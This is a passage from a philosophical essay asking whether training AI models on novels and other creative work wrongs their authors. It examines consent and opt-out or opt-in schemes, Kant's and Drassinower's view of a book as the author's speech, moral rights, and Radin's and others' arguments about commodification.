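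Selling books raises a similar difficulty, since a novelist cannot stop a politician from buying her book and studying it to improve his speeches. If the prospect of helping a bad cause gave her the power to refuse training, it would also give her the power to stop the politician from using her book. Samuel's argument explains why the power to refuse matters so much to some of the people who have it, but whether creators have it over training still depends on whether training is enough like adaptation.

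### What makes a yes valid

If developers do have to ask creators for consent, that consent must also be valid. Simmons lists the requirements in *Consent* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The person must know the crucial facts, intend to give permission, be competent to decide and choose freely. What she agrees to must also be acceptable. A contract to become a slave, for example, is not binding.

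Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, doubt that anyone can meaningfully consent to everything a generative model might do with what they provide, because nobody could list every possible output beforehand. They imagine a voice actor who records speech for a system that narrates audiobooks. The same model could later produce hate speech or a political endorsement in that voice.

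Manson would not accept that this rules out consent, because people never know everything about what they consent to. Someone who lends a camera does not know which pictures the borrower will take. People who give blood to a biobank, a store of samples for medical research, can permit research in general without knowing which studies will follow. Their permission is broad, but it does not let the biobank pass their data to insurers or the police. Manson notes that the standard in medical ethics is stricter and requires detailed information about particular uses.

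Manson's reply seems right about the novelist. She can permit training without foreseeing every sentence the model will write, provided she knows what kind of use she is permitting. She needs to know whether the model is commercial, whether users can ask it to imitate her by name, and whether the developer may pass her book on or use it to train later models. The voice actor's case is different because the outputs seem to come from her. If she agreed only to let her voice be used for audiobooks, a developer who allows it to be used for political endorsements goes beyond what she agreed to.

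Valid consent is harder to give when a work may be used for years. Creative workers in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) wanted to know how long a company would keep their work, and whether it would keep it after they left. Almost all of them said that generative AI could not yet replace them, but many worried about later versions, so consent given now might harm them later. Pistilli and Trevelin add that withdrawing consent does little after training, because removing one person's influence from a finished model is technically hard, and full retraining is slow and expensive. Irreversible consent can still be valid, as it is for surgery, but only if the person knows that she cannot take it back.

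A novelist who accepts a developer's offer of $50 to train on her book has probably consented, even though the price is bad. She could have kept the book out of the model by saying no, and she would have lost nothing she already had. Simmons counts exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage among the things that can invalidate consent, which might mean that she didn't consent, but that conclusion seems too strong. If her publisher had threatened to drop her next book unless she agreed, it would be much harder to call her choice free.

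Consent has no effect if the person giving it lacks the power to do so. Manson describes joint owners, one of whom sells an object without telling the other. If the other then lets a friend use it, his permission has no effect, though he gave it sincerely. A publisher's consent to AI training may fail for the same reason. A 1998 contract for a novel may give the publisher every electronic right, including some that nobody had yet imagined. Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, considers people who sign a contract without reading the small print. They may well be bound by what it specifies, but no clause written in 1998 specified generative AI. The publisher may have the legal right to license the novel, but it is doubtful that the author gave it the moral power to consent for her.

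A developer seeking consent to use a work often has several people to ask. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, point out that one music track can involve singers, a songwriter, a producer, sound engineers and another musician whose recording it samples. Some folk songs have no traceable author, and the communities that cherish them may not think of them as anyone's property. For these songs, a rule based on individual consent does not tell a developer whom to ask.

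Creators who are dead or untraceable cannot be asked for consent. Simmons accepts hypothetical consent only where the person herself would have consented if able, as when doctors treat an unconscious patient. What a perfectly rational person would accept does not count, because that argument is really about whether the arrangement is good. Few dead novelists left any evidence of what they would have thought about generative AI. Their heirs can sign, but an heir may want the money, whereas a parent who consents for a child is supposed to act for the child. An heir's signature may not be enough if people can owe duties to the dead, and if they can't, only the heirs' own claims remain.

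When strangers have reposted a picture without the photographer's name, a developer can't tell whom to ask for consent. On the consent view, the developer should leave the picture out, which will usually be a small loss because one work barely changes a model.

### Opt-out, opt-in and something finer

*Win-Win* (Senftleben, 2025) explains that European Union law requires the right holder's authorisation for copying works to train AI, unless an exception applies. A 2019 directive contains such an exception for "text and data mining", an opt-out system that lets developers copy works they can lawfully access unless the right holder has expressly objected.

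Silence can sometimes be consent. Simmons imagines a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will move to Tuesday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everybody has agreed. Busbee (2023), in *Tacit Consent*, quotes the five conditions that Simmons thinks silence must meet. Opt-outs on the web fare badly against them:

| Condition | Opting out of training on the web |
|---|---|
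| The person knows that her consent is in question | Developers often collect work without telling its makers |
| She has a reasonable period to object, by a method she knows | Several methods compete, and there is no agreed standard |
| She knows when the period ends | Developers seldom say when training will start, and an objection afterwards comes too late |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | She would have to object for every copy, including copies on sites she does not control, and to every developer |
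| Objecting does not cost her a great deal | Blocking some crawlers can also remove a site from search results |

Much of the evidence for this comes from Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony AI. They cite research that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in one training dataset, CommonPool. Websites use a file called robots.txt to state what web crawlers may take. Compliance is voluntary, and Hutiri and colleagues report that many crawlers seldom check the file.

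Sometimes someone other than the creator makes the objection. *A Thousand Times No*, a conference discussion by Rendle, Archer and colleagues (2025), describes a German photographer who sued LAION, a non-profit organisation that had put his picture in a training dataset. A Hamburg court decided the case in 2024 on the separate exception for research. It also thought that a general ban on automated programs in the terms of the photo library's website would have been enough to opt out, although the library only held a licence to the picture. The case went to appeal. If the library can refuse on the photographer's behalf, its failure to refuse presumably counts against him.

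Better design could fix many of these faults. Suppose a developer wrote to every author, set a deadline three months away and included a button for refusing. Edward argues that a board member who daydreams through the chairman's question may still have consented, because he is responsible for not listening. An author who ignored the developer's letter might likewise have consented. But finding and writing to every author is most of the work of an opt-in system, so an opt-out good enough to count as consent would save developers little work. It also wouldn't help authors who have died, since they cannot object.

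One defence of case C, that an author who publishes after Parliament passes the licence thereby accepts it, fails a similar test. Her only way to object would be to stop publishing, and a professional novelist would lose too much by stopping for her silence to count as acceptance.

Opt-in fits the consent view much better than opt-out. In a draft report released in May 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office found opt-out inconsistent with the basic principle that using someone's intellectual property requires consent. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) report in *Dream Machine* that 88 per cent of the 10,112 people who answered a British government consultation through its online portal wanted licensing as the default rule, while 3 per cent backed the government's preferred opt-out. People with strong feelings about copyright are more likely to answer such consultations, so the figures are weak evidence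 of what creators as a whole think.

The main objection to opt-in is the cost of bargaining with every owner, which Gans's plan is designed to avoid. The International Center for Law & Economics expects a single large model to need thousands or even millions of deals. This may be a reason for a government to override refusals, but an owner's silence is still not consent, just as a builder who cannot find the owner of an empty plot does not have her permission to build.

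Another limit of ordinary opt-in is that a novelist who agrees to training typically agrees to whatever people later do with the model, for as long as it exists. In April 2026 Hutiri and colleagues proposed adding a consent check when someone uses the model. Creators would enter their conditions in a registry, and could change them, set a time limit or withdraw. If a user's request named a particular work or artist, software would look up the conditions and allow or refuse it. Anyone missing from the registry would count as having refused.

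One example of the idea involves the musician Grimes, who lets people use an artificial version of her voice on their own songs. A user who asked to hear "Rolling in the Deep" in her voice would be refused, because Grimes has not agreed to covers of other people's songs and the registry in the example has no entry for the song. The user could still upload his own song and have her voice sing it.

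This gives the voice actor much of what she lacked. It helps the novelist less, because the check works only when a request names someone. If a user asks for a sad thriller set in Dublin, the model draws on what it learned from her book and thousands of others, but the request contains no name to check against the registry. Hutiri and colleagues therefore keep opt-in to training as a separate control. Their scheme would also let artists control the use of their style, which copyright generally does not protect. Supporters of the consent view would have to show that artists are entitled to control their style, just as they have to show that artists are entitled to control training on their work.

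### Why agreement ends the complaint

In cases D and E, the developer asks and the novelist agrees, knowing what she is agreeing to and free to refuse. On the consent view, she has no complaint in either case. Other novelists may lose readers to the finished model, but the developer did not use their work, so they have no complaint of this kind either.

Someone who still thinks that case D is wrong has to rely on a different duty. Consent cancels only a duty owed to the person who gives it. In Healey's example, a woman who owns a great painting lets a man destroy it. He does not wrong her, but he may still act wrongly, because people may have a duty, owed to nobody in particular, to respect great art.

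Doing what someone agreed to can still wrong her. In another of Healey's examples, a patient permits a surgeon to perform either of two operations, and the surgeon picks the one she believes is worse for him. His permission allowed her to operate, but it did not release her from her duty of care. Likewise, a developer with a novelist's signed agreement might still owe her something further in how it treats her work.

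## The view that a work is the author's speech to readers

Some philosophers and lawyers think a novel is something its author says to her readers, and that unauthorised copying in general is wrong because nobody may say it for her without her authority. Even after she has signed an agreement, a developer may still owe her a duty not to speak for her, and breaking that duty would wrong her whether or not it affected her income. It is much less certain that training on her book breaks it.

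### Kant on pirate publishers

The argument comes from Immanuel Kant. In his time, German printers often reprinted one another's books without permission, including Kant's own, according to a commentary in Primary Sources on Copyright. In his 1785 essay *Of the Injustice of Counterfeiting Books*, Kant did not accuse the pirates of stealing property, because an author keeps his thoughts however many copies other people print. He also argued that publishers could not rely on a promise from their customers, since hardly anyone would buy a book on terms that made him liable if somebody used his copy for piracy.

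Kant started instead from what a publisher does. He tells the public what a writer wants to say through him, and he does not answer for any of it himself. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. In a book the author speaks to readers, and whoever publishes it delivers that speech in the author's name.
2. Someone who acts in another person's name makes that person answerable for the result.
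3. Owning an object lets a person stop others from interfering with it, but it does not let him make anyone else answerable for anything.
4. So a man who has bought a copy has no right to publish it. For that he needs the authority of the author, or of the publisher whom the author appointed.

Someone who buys a politician's old headed notepaper is in a similar position. He can write shopping lists on it or burn it, but he can't send letters on it in the politician's name.

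Kant returned to the subject in "What Is a Book?", a passage of the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he explains why piracy can look innocent. In his view, a book is a physical object, and people are generally free to copy objects they own. But it is also a speech to the public, which nobody else may deliver without the author's mandate. Moldawer (2026), in *The Emperor's New Clothes of Originality*, calls the pirate's offence "agency without authority".

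On Kant's view, the wrong of unauthorised publishing does not depend on lost sales. A pirate who gave his copies away, and made the author so famous that sales of the authorised edition doubled, would still have spoken in the author's name without authority. So would someone who published a draft that a novelist had abandoned and never meant to sell. Kant does say that the pirate must hand over his profits and make good any losses. He also argues that no author could have authorised a second publisher, since two publishers of the same book would ruin each other. A modern defender can drop the claim about ruin, because an author can say whom she has authorised.

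Kant's position on piracy is more awkward for this view. He thought the pirate violated the rights of the publisher, not those of the author, who had handed the whole business over to the publisher. The author keeps a narrower right, which is that nobody may make her speech to the public except in her name.

Kant also allowed people to do a great deal with a book. The owner of a copy may do anything with it that he can do in his own name, including burn it in front of the author. Anyone may rework a book into a substantially new one and publish that as his own. Translators need no permission, so Kant's account doesn't support the comparison between training and translation that made the consent view plausible. He excluded works of art from the author's protection. Someone who lawfully acquires a copy of a drawing may imitate it and sell the imitations, so an illustrator whose pictures were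 used to train an image generator has no complaint under the 1785 essay.

A developer that buys Andrea Bartz's *The Lost Night* and uses it to adjust a model's weights seems to be acting in its own name, and it is not telling any reader that Bartz is speaking.

### Drassinower and uses that address no one

The best-known modern version of the argument comes from Abraham Drassinower, a law professor in Toronto. His *What's Wrong with Copying?* (2015) treats copyright infringement as appropriating another person's speech without permission. He thinks copyright law already contains this idea, and his main evidence is the rule that someone who independently creates the same work does not infringe.

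If two poets who have never heard of each other write the same poem, word for word, American and Canadian law gives each of them a copyright, and neither infringes the other's. Under patent law, by contrast, someone who independently invents an existing mousetrap gets no patent. Drassinower (2019), in *Death in Copyright*, infers that copyright can't be ownership of a string of words, because then the second poet would be trespassing on the first poet's property. He concludes that the law must protect each poet's act of saying the words, and writes that "a book is not a thing but a communicative act."

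Drassinower also thinks that an author's copyright should end when she dies, because an act belongs to the person who performed it. But in *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, an English translation of part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that plagiarizing a dead author violates the author's rights. People who think of books as speech can therefore disagree about whether misusing the work of a novelist who died last year could wrong her.

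If a work is its author's speech, she has to put up with replies, and this limits what she can forbid. Drassinower says in the abstract of "Copyright Infringement as Compelled Speech" that an author's rights must leave other people free to answer her, even when they have to copy her work to do so. On this view, her rights also cover only uses that communicate the work.

In *Copyright use and the many faces of property*, Borghi explains what this last restriction leaves out. One company stored copies of students' essays so that its software could detect plagiarism, and Google scanned books so that people could search inside them. American courts excused both as fair use. Drassinower thinks the question of fairness should never have come up, because neither company had used the works *as works*. The plagiarism checker, for example, only processed text. A parodist does use a work as a work,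 so it makes sense to ask whether the parody is fair.

Training looks much like plagiarism checking. Jessica Silbey, who reviewed Drassinower's later essay on readership for the online journal Jotwell, concludes that his theory would make it lawful to copy books to build language models, even if developers had downloaded millions of books without permission, and even if readers came to prefer the machine's writing. The judge in the Bartz case did not go nearly as far, since he refused to excuse the pirated library.

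Critics doubt that the theory explains copyright. McDonagh (2016), in *Two questions for Professor Drassinower*, objects that it fits little besides literary texts. The word "music" does not appear in the index of Drassinower's 2015 book, and it is hard to say what a rhythm communicates, or how anyone could compel a composer to say it. Chatterjee (2024), in *Property, Speech, and Authorship*, argues that Kant's reasoning cannot justify anything like copyright, and that a deeply personal tie between author and work would even count against it. Companies buy and sell copyrights, which is odd if copyright protects a person's own act of speaking. A novelist can accept both criticisms and still say that someone who speaks in her name without authority wrongs her, but a composer or an illustrator may need a different argument.

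### The argument from non-expressive use

Many lawyers who defend training rely on copyright law rather than Kant. Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas. So these lawyers argue that copying a novel only to extract patterns, when nobody reads or enjoys it as a novel, is a "non-expressive use" that needs no permission.

Brauneis replies in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts, 2024) that lawyers have used the word "expression" in three senses.

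| Sense of "expression" | What it covers | Does a machine use it in training? | Does a human author use it in learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | The words, images or sounds that make up the work | Yes | Yes |
| Actionable | Enough of the work for the result to infringe copyright | Rarely | Rarely |
| Felt | The enjoyment or other response that someone has to the work | No | Yes |

The only difference between the machine and the human student is that the student feels a work's expression. If training were free because it seldom uses actionable expression, human learning would have to be free too, and the law has never made it so. Authors usually pay, directly or indirectly, for most of the copyrighted works they learn from. Brauneis thinks that feeling a work's expression should make no legal difference, because copyright protects what people learn from a work as well as the pleasure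 they take in it, so a student who works through a French grammar without enjoying it has still used it.

This is a good answer to the claim that training extracts only facts. It is a weaker answer to Drassinower, although Brauneis groups him with supporters of the non-expressive argument. Drassinower can agree that the machine processes every word the novelist chose and still say that nobody has addressed those words to anyone.

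### What follows if a machine does not read

Developers also compare training to reading, which requires no permission. Brauneis doubts the comparison because a program has no feelings about a novel that it could remember or act on, and because training probably exceeds the human limits that the law assumed when it let people read without permission. If the machine does not read, a developer can argue that training takes nobody's speech, but can't also defend training as a kind of reading.

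The same fact can support a stronger complaint. Drassinower (2024), in *The Work of Readership in Copyright*, describes reading as work. The reader has only the words and must get from them to the idea, just as the author got from the idea to the words. Reading is therefore "not data ingestion". Silbey concludes that training lies outside copyright, but someone who sees a novel as half of an exchange could conclude that a company that feeds it to a program has taken a person's speech and treated it as a mere thing. John Updike had a similar worry in 2006 about plans to scan and merge the world's books. In a passage that appears in *Two Ways of Looking at a Printed Book*, he called the printed book the site of "an encounter, in silence, of two minds".

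Neither conclusion follows from the premise that machines don't read. To show that training takes nobody's speech, developers must also assume that the only thing we owe a speaker, as a speaker, is not to speak for her. Everyday examples support this assumption. Booksellers pulp unsold novels, decorators buy old books by the yard, and scholars count the words in books. None of these people treats the book as speech, and none seems to wrong its author, though she may be hurt by how her book is used.

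Training misuses an author's speech only if people owe it to her to treat her work as speech, or at least to ask before treating it as anything else. That broad premise would also condemn a decorator who uses books as ornaments. A narrower version would forbid only using a person's speech as raw material for more writing aimed at the same readers. It would allow a plagiarism checker, which produces nothing for readers, and forbid training a chatbot that writes novels. But the wrong then lies largely in what the developer is making, and the argument again depends on comparing training with adaptation. If the complaint is instead that her novel became one replaceable item among millions, it is a complaint about commodification.

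Borghi agrees that the works have become "raw material for algorithms", but he thinks the problem lies in who owns the result. He compares the case of Moore, a leukaemia patient whose body fluids and other material researchers used to develop a cell line, which was patented and sold. The Supreme Court of California rejected Moore's claim to own the material or the products, though it let him sue for breach of his carers' duty to him. Similarly, a developer that uses books freely, on the ground that the law does not count this as a use, can become the exclusive owner of the model. A developer could meet this worry by giving the model away, without asking any novelist for permission. So the complaint belongs to the public, and it does not show that the developer wronged any particular author.

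The developers' premise is easier to defend because it fits what people already accept about pulping novels and counting their words. But neither practice produces something that writes new novels, so both may be a poor guide to training.

### Whether moral rights reach training

Many legal systems already protect authors from some wrongs that payment does not settle. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives an author the right to claim authorship of her work and to object to distortion, mutilation or other "derogatory action" that would damage her honour or reputation. She keeps these moral rights even after selling her economic rights. C4SIF's *Moral Rights Another IP Abomination* (2026), written by an opponent of copyright, reproduces the text of the article.

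Neither the right of attribution nor the right of integrity fits training well. Attribution matters when someone presents a work to an audience, and a tokenised copy has no audience. The developer alters the text to prepare it for training, but no reader thinks less of the author as a result.

The author has a much better case against some of the output. If a chatbot prints three pages of her novel without her name, the developer has denied her credit. If it writes a racist story and presents it as hers, she also has a complaint like Kant's, because readers will hold her responsible for something she never said.

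It can be hard to tell whether someone has distorted a work even when there is a performance to judge, and training involves no performance. McDonagh describes two attempts to stage *Waiting for Godot* with women, against the wishes of Samuel Beckett's estate. A French court stopped one production because of Beckett's moral right of integrity, and an Italian court allowed the other because of the performers' freedom of speech. McDonagh asks which of these cases involved compelled speech, if infringement is compelled speech. The French ruling silenced the actors, while the Italian one let them use Beckett's words in a way he would have hated.

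Jenkins (2025), in *A Principle of Artistic Data Sovereignty*, thinks that such a claim against training would require artistically harmful output. It would also require transparency about training data, presumably because an author could not otherwise connect the output to her work. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave some idea of what "harmful" might mean in *Deckmyn* (2014). A Belgian politician had handed out calendars that parodied the cover of a well-known comic book, and the rights holders thought the parody discriminatory. The court held that judges must take into account the rights holders' legitimate interest in not being associated with such a message, but training by itself does not associate an author with any message.

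Training on a novelist's books could damage her reputation even if the model never produced any output, but only if people heard about the training. Suppose she has campaigned against AI, and a developer advertises that its model learned from her books. Her readers may conclude that she sold out. The damage comes from the advertisement, so training on her books in secret would not cause it.

The right not to speak protects authors who want to publish nothing. Hugenholtz (2026), in *Copyright, Freedom of Expression and the World Cup*, treats it as part of freedom of expression and connects it with an author's moral right to decide whether to publish her work. The right not to speak covers a draft that a novelist has abandoned. If a developer obtained the draft and trained a model on it, she could immediately complain about her privacy, but the developer would not have made her speak unless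 the model could repeat the draft to someone. Hugenholtz leaves open whether training is an "expressive use" or only "data mining".

Memorisation blurs the line between training and output. Kant called a printed copy the "mute instrument" for delivering an author's speech. If a skilled user can extract almost a whole novel from a downloadable model, as researchers did with Harry Potter, the model looks like another such instrument. A company that releases the model has arguably published the novel without authority, even if nobody ever extracts it. If the model retained little of a particular book, the company has not published that book, so whether its author has a complaint may depend on what the model happened to retain.

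### Speech in the five cases

If people owe an author only the duty not to speak for her, training by itself does not wrong the novelist in any of the five cases. In cases A and B, she has a complaint if the developer releases a model that can reproduce her book or one that attributes to her things she did not write. The payment in case B may compensate her for this, but it does not give the developer the authority it lacked at the time.

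Case C depends on what Parliament licenses. If it let any press print her novel at a fixed royalty, Kant's argument would count against this however high the royalty, because publishers she had never chosen would be speaking in her name. A licence to train does not have this effect unless it also lets developers reproduce the book for users.

But if people must also treat her work as speech unless she agrees otherwise, training wrongs her in A, B and C, and the money doesn't change that.

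In cases D and E the novelist has agreed to training, so she has no complaint about it on either version of the view. But that agreement does not cover a chatbot that gives interviews as her or signs her name to its stories. Selling her economic rights does not remove her moral rights, though some countries let authors waive them. The developer in case E has to be just as careful as the one in case D, since a free chatbot can attribute to her things she never said as easily as a paid one can.

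## The view that training turns creative work into a commodity

In case D, the novelist has freely agreed to a developer's generous offer. She has lost no income, and nobody has spoken in her name. Some critics of markets would still be uneasy, because they think people can value a thing in the wrong way even in a fair sale between willing parties. On this view, training treats a novel as a commodity, something that money or a substitute can replace without loss, and the novelist may have taken part in a wrong even though she was well paid.

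### Radin's marks of a commodity

The American legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin has worked out much of this view. She starts from the idea that people are attached to their property in different ways. Insurance money makes up for a ring stolen from a jeweller's stock, but not for a widow's stolen wedding ring, even if it would buy an identical one. In *Market-Inalienability* (1987), Radin calls property like the jeweller's ring fungible, because its owner could swap it for money or another item and be no worse off. She calls property like the widow's ring personal, because its owner has come to identify with it.

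People can treat something as a commodity without selling it. In *Compensation and Commensurability* (1993), Radin quotes Richard Posner, a judge and leading figure in the economic analysis of law, who described children as a "household commodity". Posner was not proposing to sell children, but Radin thinks such talk matters because the terms people use to think about a thing shape how they treat it, and something that seems detachable from a person becomes easier to take away.

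In her book *Contested Commodities* (1996), Radin lists four marks of a commodity:

1. Objectification: people treat the thing as an object to use as they please.
2. Fungibility: they can exchange it for another of its kind without loss.
3. Commensurability: they can rank its value against the value of other things on a single scale.
4. Money equivalence: that scale is money.

Commensurability does not require money. Two farmers who barter a cow for a boat have put the two on one scale. Selling the cow for money would put it on the same scale as everything else that people sell. Agmon (2024), in *The moral limits of what, exactly?*, thinks this difference may matter morally.

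Radin accepts that something can be bought and sold without becoming merely a commodity. Many people earn a salary for work they also care about, and many love a house they could sell. Radin calls this incomplete commodification. Money changes hands, but the price does not capture what the thing means to the people involved, and the law may restrict the trade for that reason. In Geddes and Radin's *Interview with Margaret Jane Radin* (2003), she says that non-market aspects of life run through even the market part of the social world.

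### The same novel in a shop and in a training set

A training licence shows most of Radin's marks of commodification more clearly than a bookshop sale does. This suggests a reply to the objection that it may seem odd to complain that AI licensing makes creative work a commodity, since writers and painters have sold their work for centuries.

A reader who buys a novel can treat it as a mere object, but to get what she paid for, she has to follow the author's sentences and think about what they mean. A developer that licenses the same novel wants only the sequence of tokens, and its engineers never need to know what the book is about. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on machine learning, distinguishes a creative work from the quantified data object that people make out of it. This distinction gives a developer only limited support for claiming that it uses the data as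 a tool and leaves the novel alone, because the data's usefulness depends on preserving the novelist's words in her order.

Readers can exchange one copy of a novel for another, but they will seldom accept a different novel instead. A developer with a million books, however, could lose any one of them without noticing. In an essay for Elkin-Koren and Netanel's *The Commodification of Information* (2002), Radin remarked that "content" had become a word for things that are interchangeable with other content of the same market value. The description fits training imperfectly, because a good novel is replaceable mainly by other good writing. Anthropic wanted books like Bartz's for their creative expression, and parking regulations would not have been a substitute.

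An author's work is not replaceable when a developer fine-tunes a model to write like that author. Chakrabarty and Dhillon needed Ottessa Moshfegh's own books to imitate her. The complaint that training treats works as interchangeable is therefore weakest in this case, where the argument for asking permission is strongest. That complaint is strongest for an obscure novel in an enormous collection, where the author has the least at stake.

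Shops also price novels on the same scale as other goods, and a paperback costs about as much as lunch, but few buyers conclude that the two are worth the same. In *The Meanings of Money*, Carruthers argues that money imposes a single dimension of value and that people use various practices to limit its reach. Training leaves less room for such practices, because it scores the model's predictions for every text, from a love poem to a tax form, with the same measure of error. Some companies want to go further. Musical AI, a start-up that Woodbridge and O'Hare describe, proposes to calculate how much each input contributed to a model's output and to license it accordingly. Each song would then earn its own sum, so songs would no longer be interchangeable, but each would still be assigned a number.

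Shops often charge the same for a masterpiece and a forgettable thriller, which suggests that nobody treats the price as a judgment of the book's worth. When a developer licenses a book for training, however, the fee may be the only value it places on the book. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a study of queer and disabled fiction writers' experiences with generative AI, describes a deal in which HarperCollins let non-fiction authors opt in to training by an unnamed AI company for several thousand dollars, to be split between author and publisher. An author who accepts need not think the money is equivalent to her book, just as a father who takes a better-paid job abroad need not think the extra salary is equivalent to a year with his children.

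Selling art in shops has therefore left it incompletely commodified, because people still buy a particular novel to read it. A wholesaler may think of books as interchangeable units, but his trade exists because people read them. Under a training licence, the developer pays for a use in which nobody reads the book.

The developer can answer that people can still buy and read the novel after it is licensed, without even knowing about the deal. There is a little evidence that people can keep pricing and appreciation separate. The legal scholar Stephen Clowney interviewed 20 professional art appraisers, who said that they could "easily and completely compartmentalize" their work and their private experience of art. Conversable Economist's *Some Thoughts on Commodification* (2020), which reports the interviews, suggests that the separation may be less complete than they think. Twenty self-reports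 cannot settle the matter, but they make it hard to maintain that pricing a painting automatically spoils it for the person who sets the price. A training licence seems to make the novel a commodity in the developer's dealings with it without changing how most readers relate to it.

### Why the way people value a novel might matter

Treating a novel as a commodity is a fault only if there is a better way to treat it. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people properly value different things in different ways. Besides use, she lists respect, appreciation, consideration and love, each with its own attitudes and standards of behavior. Someone who inherits his grandmother's quilt and cuts it up for cleaning rags makes a mistake even if he needs rags, because he values the quilt only as material when it deserves another kind of regard.

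On Anderson's definition, which Agmon quotes, people treat a good as a commodity if they value it exclusively as an object of use that they can own, and if market norms govern how they produce, exchange and distribute it. Engineers at an AI company may value novels in other ways, and even love them, but Anderson would ask whether the practice of training leaves any room for that love. It seems not to, because the engineers would process a book in the same way if they despised it.

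In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Michael Sandel, another American philosopher, distinguishes this kind of objection to markets, which he calls the corruption objection, from the fairness objection. The fairness objection is that people who sell out of need do not choose freely, and it disappears once buyer and seller bargain as equals. The corruption objection is that buying and selling some goods degrades them, however fair the terms. One of Sandel's examples is a best man who buys his wedding toast. Even if the price is fair and the speech is better than he could have written, the groom would probably be disappointed to learn that he bought it.

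Unlike the novelist who took $50 from a weak bargaining position, the novelist in case D has no fairness complaint, so any objection to her deal must concern corruption. Sandel acknowledges that corruption arguments depend on some idea of what a good is for, so this objection needs an idea of what novels are for. The purpose of a wedding toast is easy to state because everyone expects it to come from a friend. The purpose of a novel is harder to state. Samuel Johnson thought that only a blockhead ever wrote for anything except money, but novelists have also written for art and for political causes.

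In *The Gift* (1983), the essayist Lewis Hyde argues that a work of art belongs to both a market and a gift economy, and that it can survive without the market but not without the gift. He sees the artist's talent as an unearned gift, and thinks a reader moved by a novel receives something that the cover price did not buy. Hyde accepts that artists need to earn money, and says they can protect their gift by making the work first, on its own terms, and selling it afterwards. The novelist in case D did this, because she finished her book before any developer approached her. Hyde's account would count more heavily against a developer that paid novelists by the word to write books only for training, with no prospect of readers.

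Martin Heidegger described a related fault that has nothing to do with money. He thought that modern technology leads people to see everything as "standing-reserve", or stock kept ready for use. Wefing (2024), in *The threat of AI*, explains this with Heidegger's example of a hydroelectric dam, which leads people to see the river as essentially a source of power.

Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, applies Heidegger's idea to the networks inside language models, which weigh the positions in a passage on a common scale, so that more weight on one leaves less for the rest. Shakeri offers this as an interpretation and does not claim that machines see the world as Heidegger thought modern people do. The weights help predict words and do not rank books by merit. Heidegger's idea fits Anthropic's central library better, because the books there were stored until engineers needed them.

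### From a misvalued work to a wronged writer

Even if training AI on novels means valuing them wrongly, that is a mistake about novels. The argument from commodification needs a further premise to show that this mistake wrongs the people who wrote them. Suppose a millionaire buys a fine painting because it is the right size to cover a damp patch. He values it badly, and the painter might wince if she knew. But she sold it to him at a price she liked, and it is hard to see what he owes her.

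Radin supplies one such premise, that creative work is part of its maker. She counts a person's work, politics and friendships among the things that can be integral to the self. She writes that workers who do not regard their labour as a commodity are alienated from people who do, because those people fail to see them as whole persons. She says explicitly that talking about their labour as a commodity can wrong them. If a novel is part of its author, a developer who treats it as interchangeable treats part of the author as interchangeable.

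Radin counts an attachment as personal only if it forms part of a good human life, which excludes a robber baron's devotion to his business empire. A novelist's attachment to a book that took years to write probably qualifies, but some novelists regard their books as products. In *Trading in Controversy*, Duxbury (1997) reports a standing criticism of Radin that there is no social consensus about which property is personal. He also objects that he knows the market price of his own wedding ring but does not value it that way.

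A harder problem is that the novelist published the book. The widow suffers because her ring is gone, whereas the novelist still has her novel and has been selling copies to strangers for years. So this premise supports a complaint from, at most, a novelist who identifies with her book and whom nobody asked. In case D, the novelist has decided for herself what the book is to her. In *Invaluable Goods*, a review of Radin's book, the economist Kenneth Arrow doubted that the law is any better than individuals at judging which goods are too personal to sell, and philosophers may be no better at it either. If the deal leads her to think of her own writing as mere content, that may be a loss, but the developer did not wrong her by accepting her offer.

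Karl Marx made the stronger claim that the worker "becomes an ever cheaper commodity the more commodities he creates", in a passage that *Economic Analysis Leads to Commodification* reproduces from Radin. This might describe a novelist whose earlier books help a machine to write new ones. But her falling market value is an economic harm, which better pay or bargaining power would address.

Another premise is that treating the work badly shows disrespect for the person who made it. Suppose you spend a day cooking for a friend, and he scrapes his plate into the dog's bowl in front of you. The food was not part of you, and it did not go to waste, but you have a complaint because he treated your effort as if it were nothing. This kind of complaint belongs to the individual whose effort was slighted. A novelist could similarly say that an AI developer treated five years of her work as bulk material.

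Whether an act is insulting depends on the relationship, though. A customer who takes his leftovers home to the dog insults nobody, even if the chef would be sorry to know, because he paid for the meal and she did not cook it as a favour. The developer in case D resembles this customer, and it also asked the creator beforehand whether she minded. In case A, the developer is more like someone who walks into the kitchen and takes the food. It may feel no contempt for the novelist, or may never have heard of her, but indifference is also disrespectful when a person is owed some regard, and the most obvious way to show regard is to ask her. So this premise supports a complaint in case A but very little complaint in case D. It also assumes that what an act expresses can make it wrong, which some philosophers deny.

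Case B depends on what the later payment means. Radin notes that people can understand a court award of $100,000 for a lost arm in two ways. They may see it as the price of the arm, as if the victim had sold it, or as redress, which shows publicly that she had a right and that the injurer was at fault, without implying that an arm is equal in value to any sum of money. A developer that pays the novelist and admits that it should have asked her first is offering redress. If it pays the same amount but regards the book as bought, it repeats the original slight.

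The compulsory licence in case C could still treat novels as commodities, even though nobody haggles and no developer can outbid another. This follows from Agmon's distinction between commodification and marketisation. If a state bought surrogacy at a fixed price and allocated it by lottery, anyone who objects to buying and selling surrogacy would still object. The same holds for novels. A flat rate per book even strengthens one mark of commodification, fungibility, because the law then treats every novel as equal to every other, whereas a novelist who negotiates can insist that hers is different.

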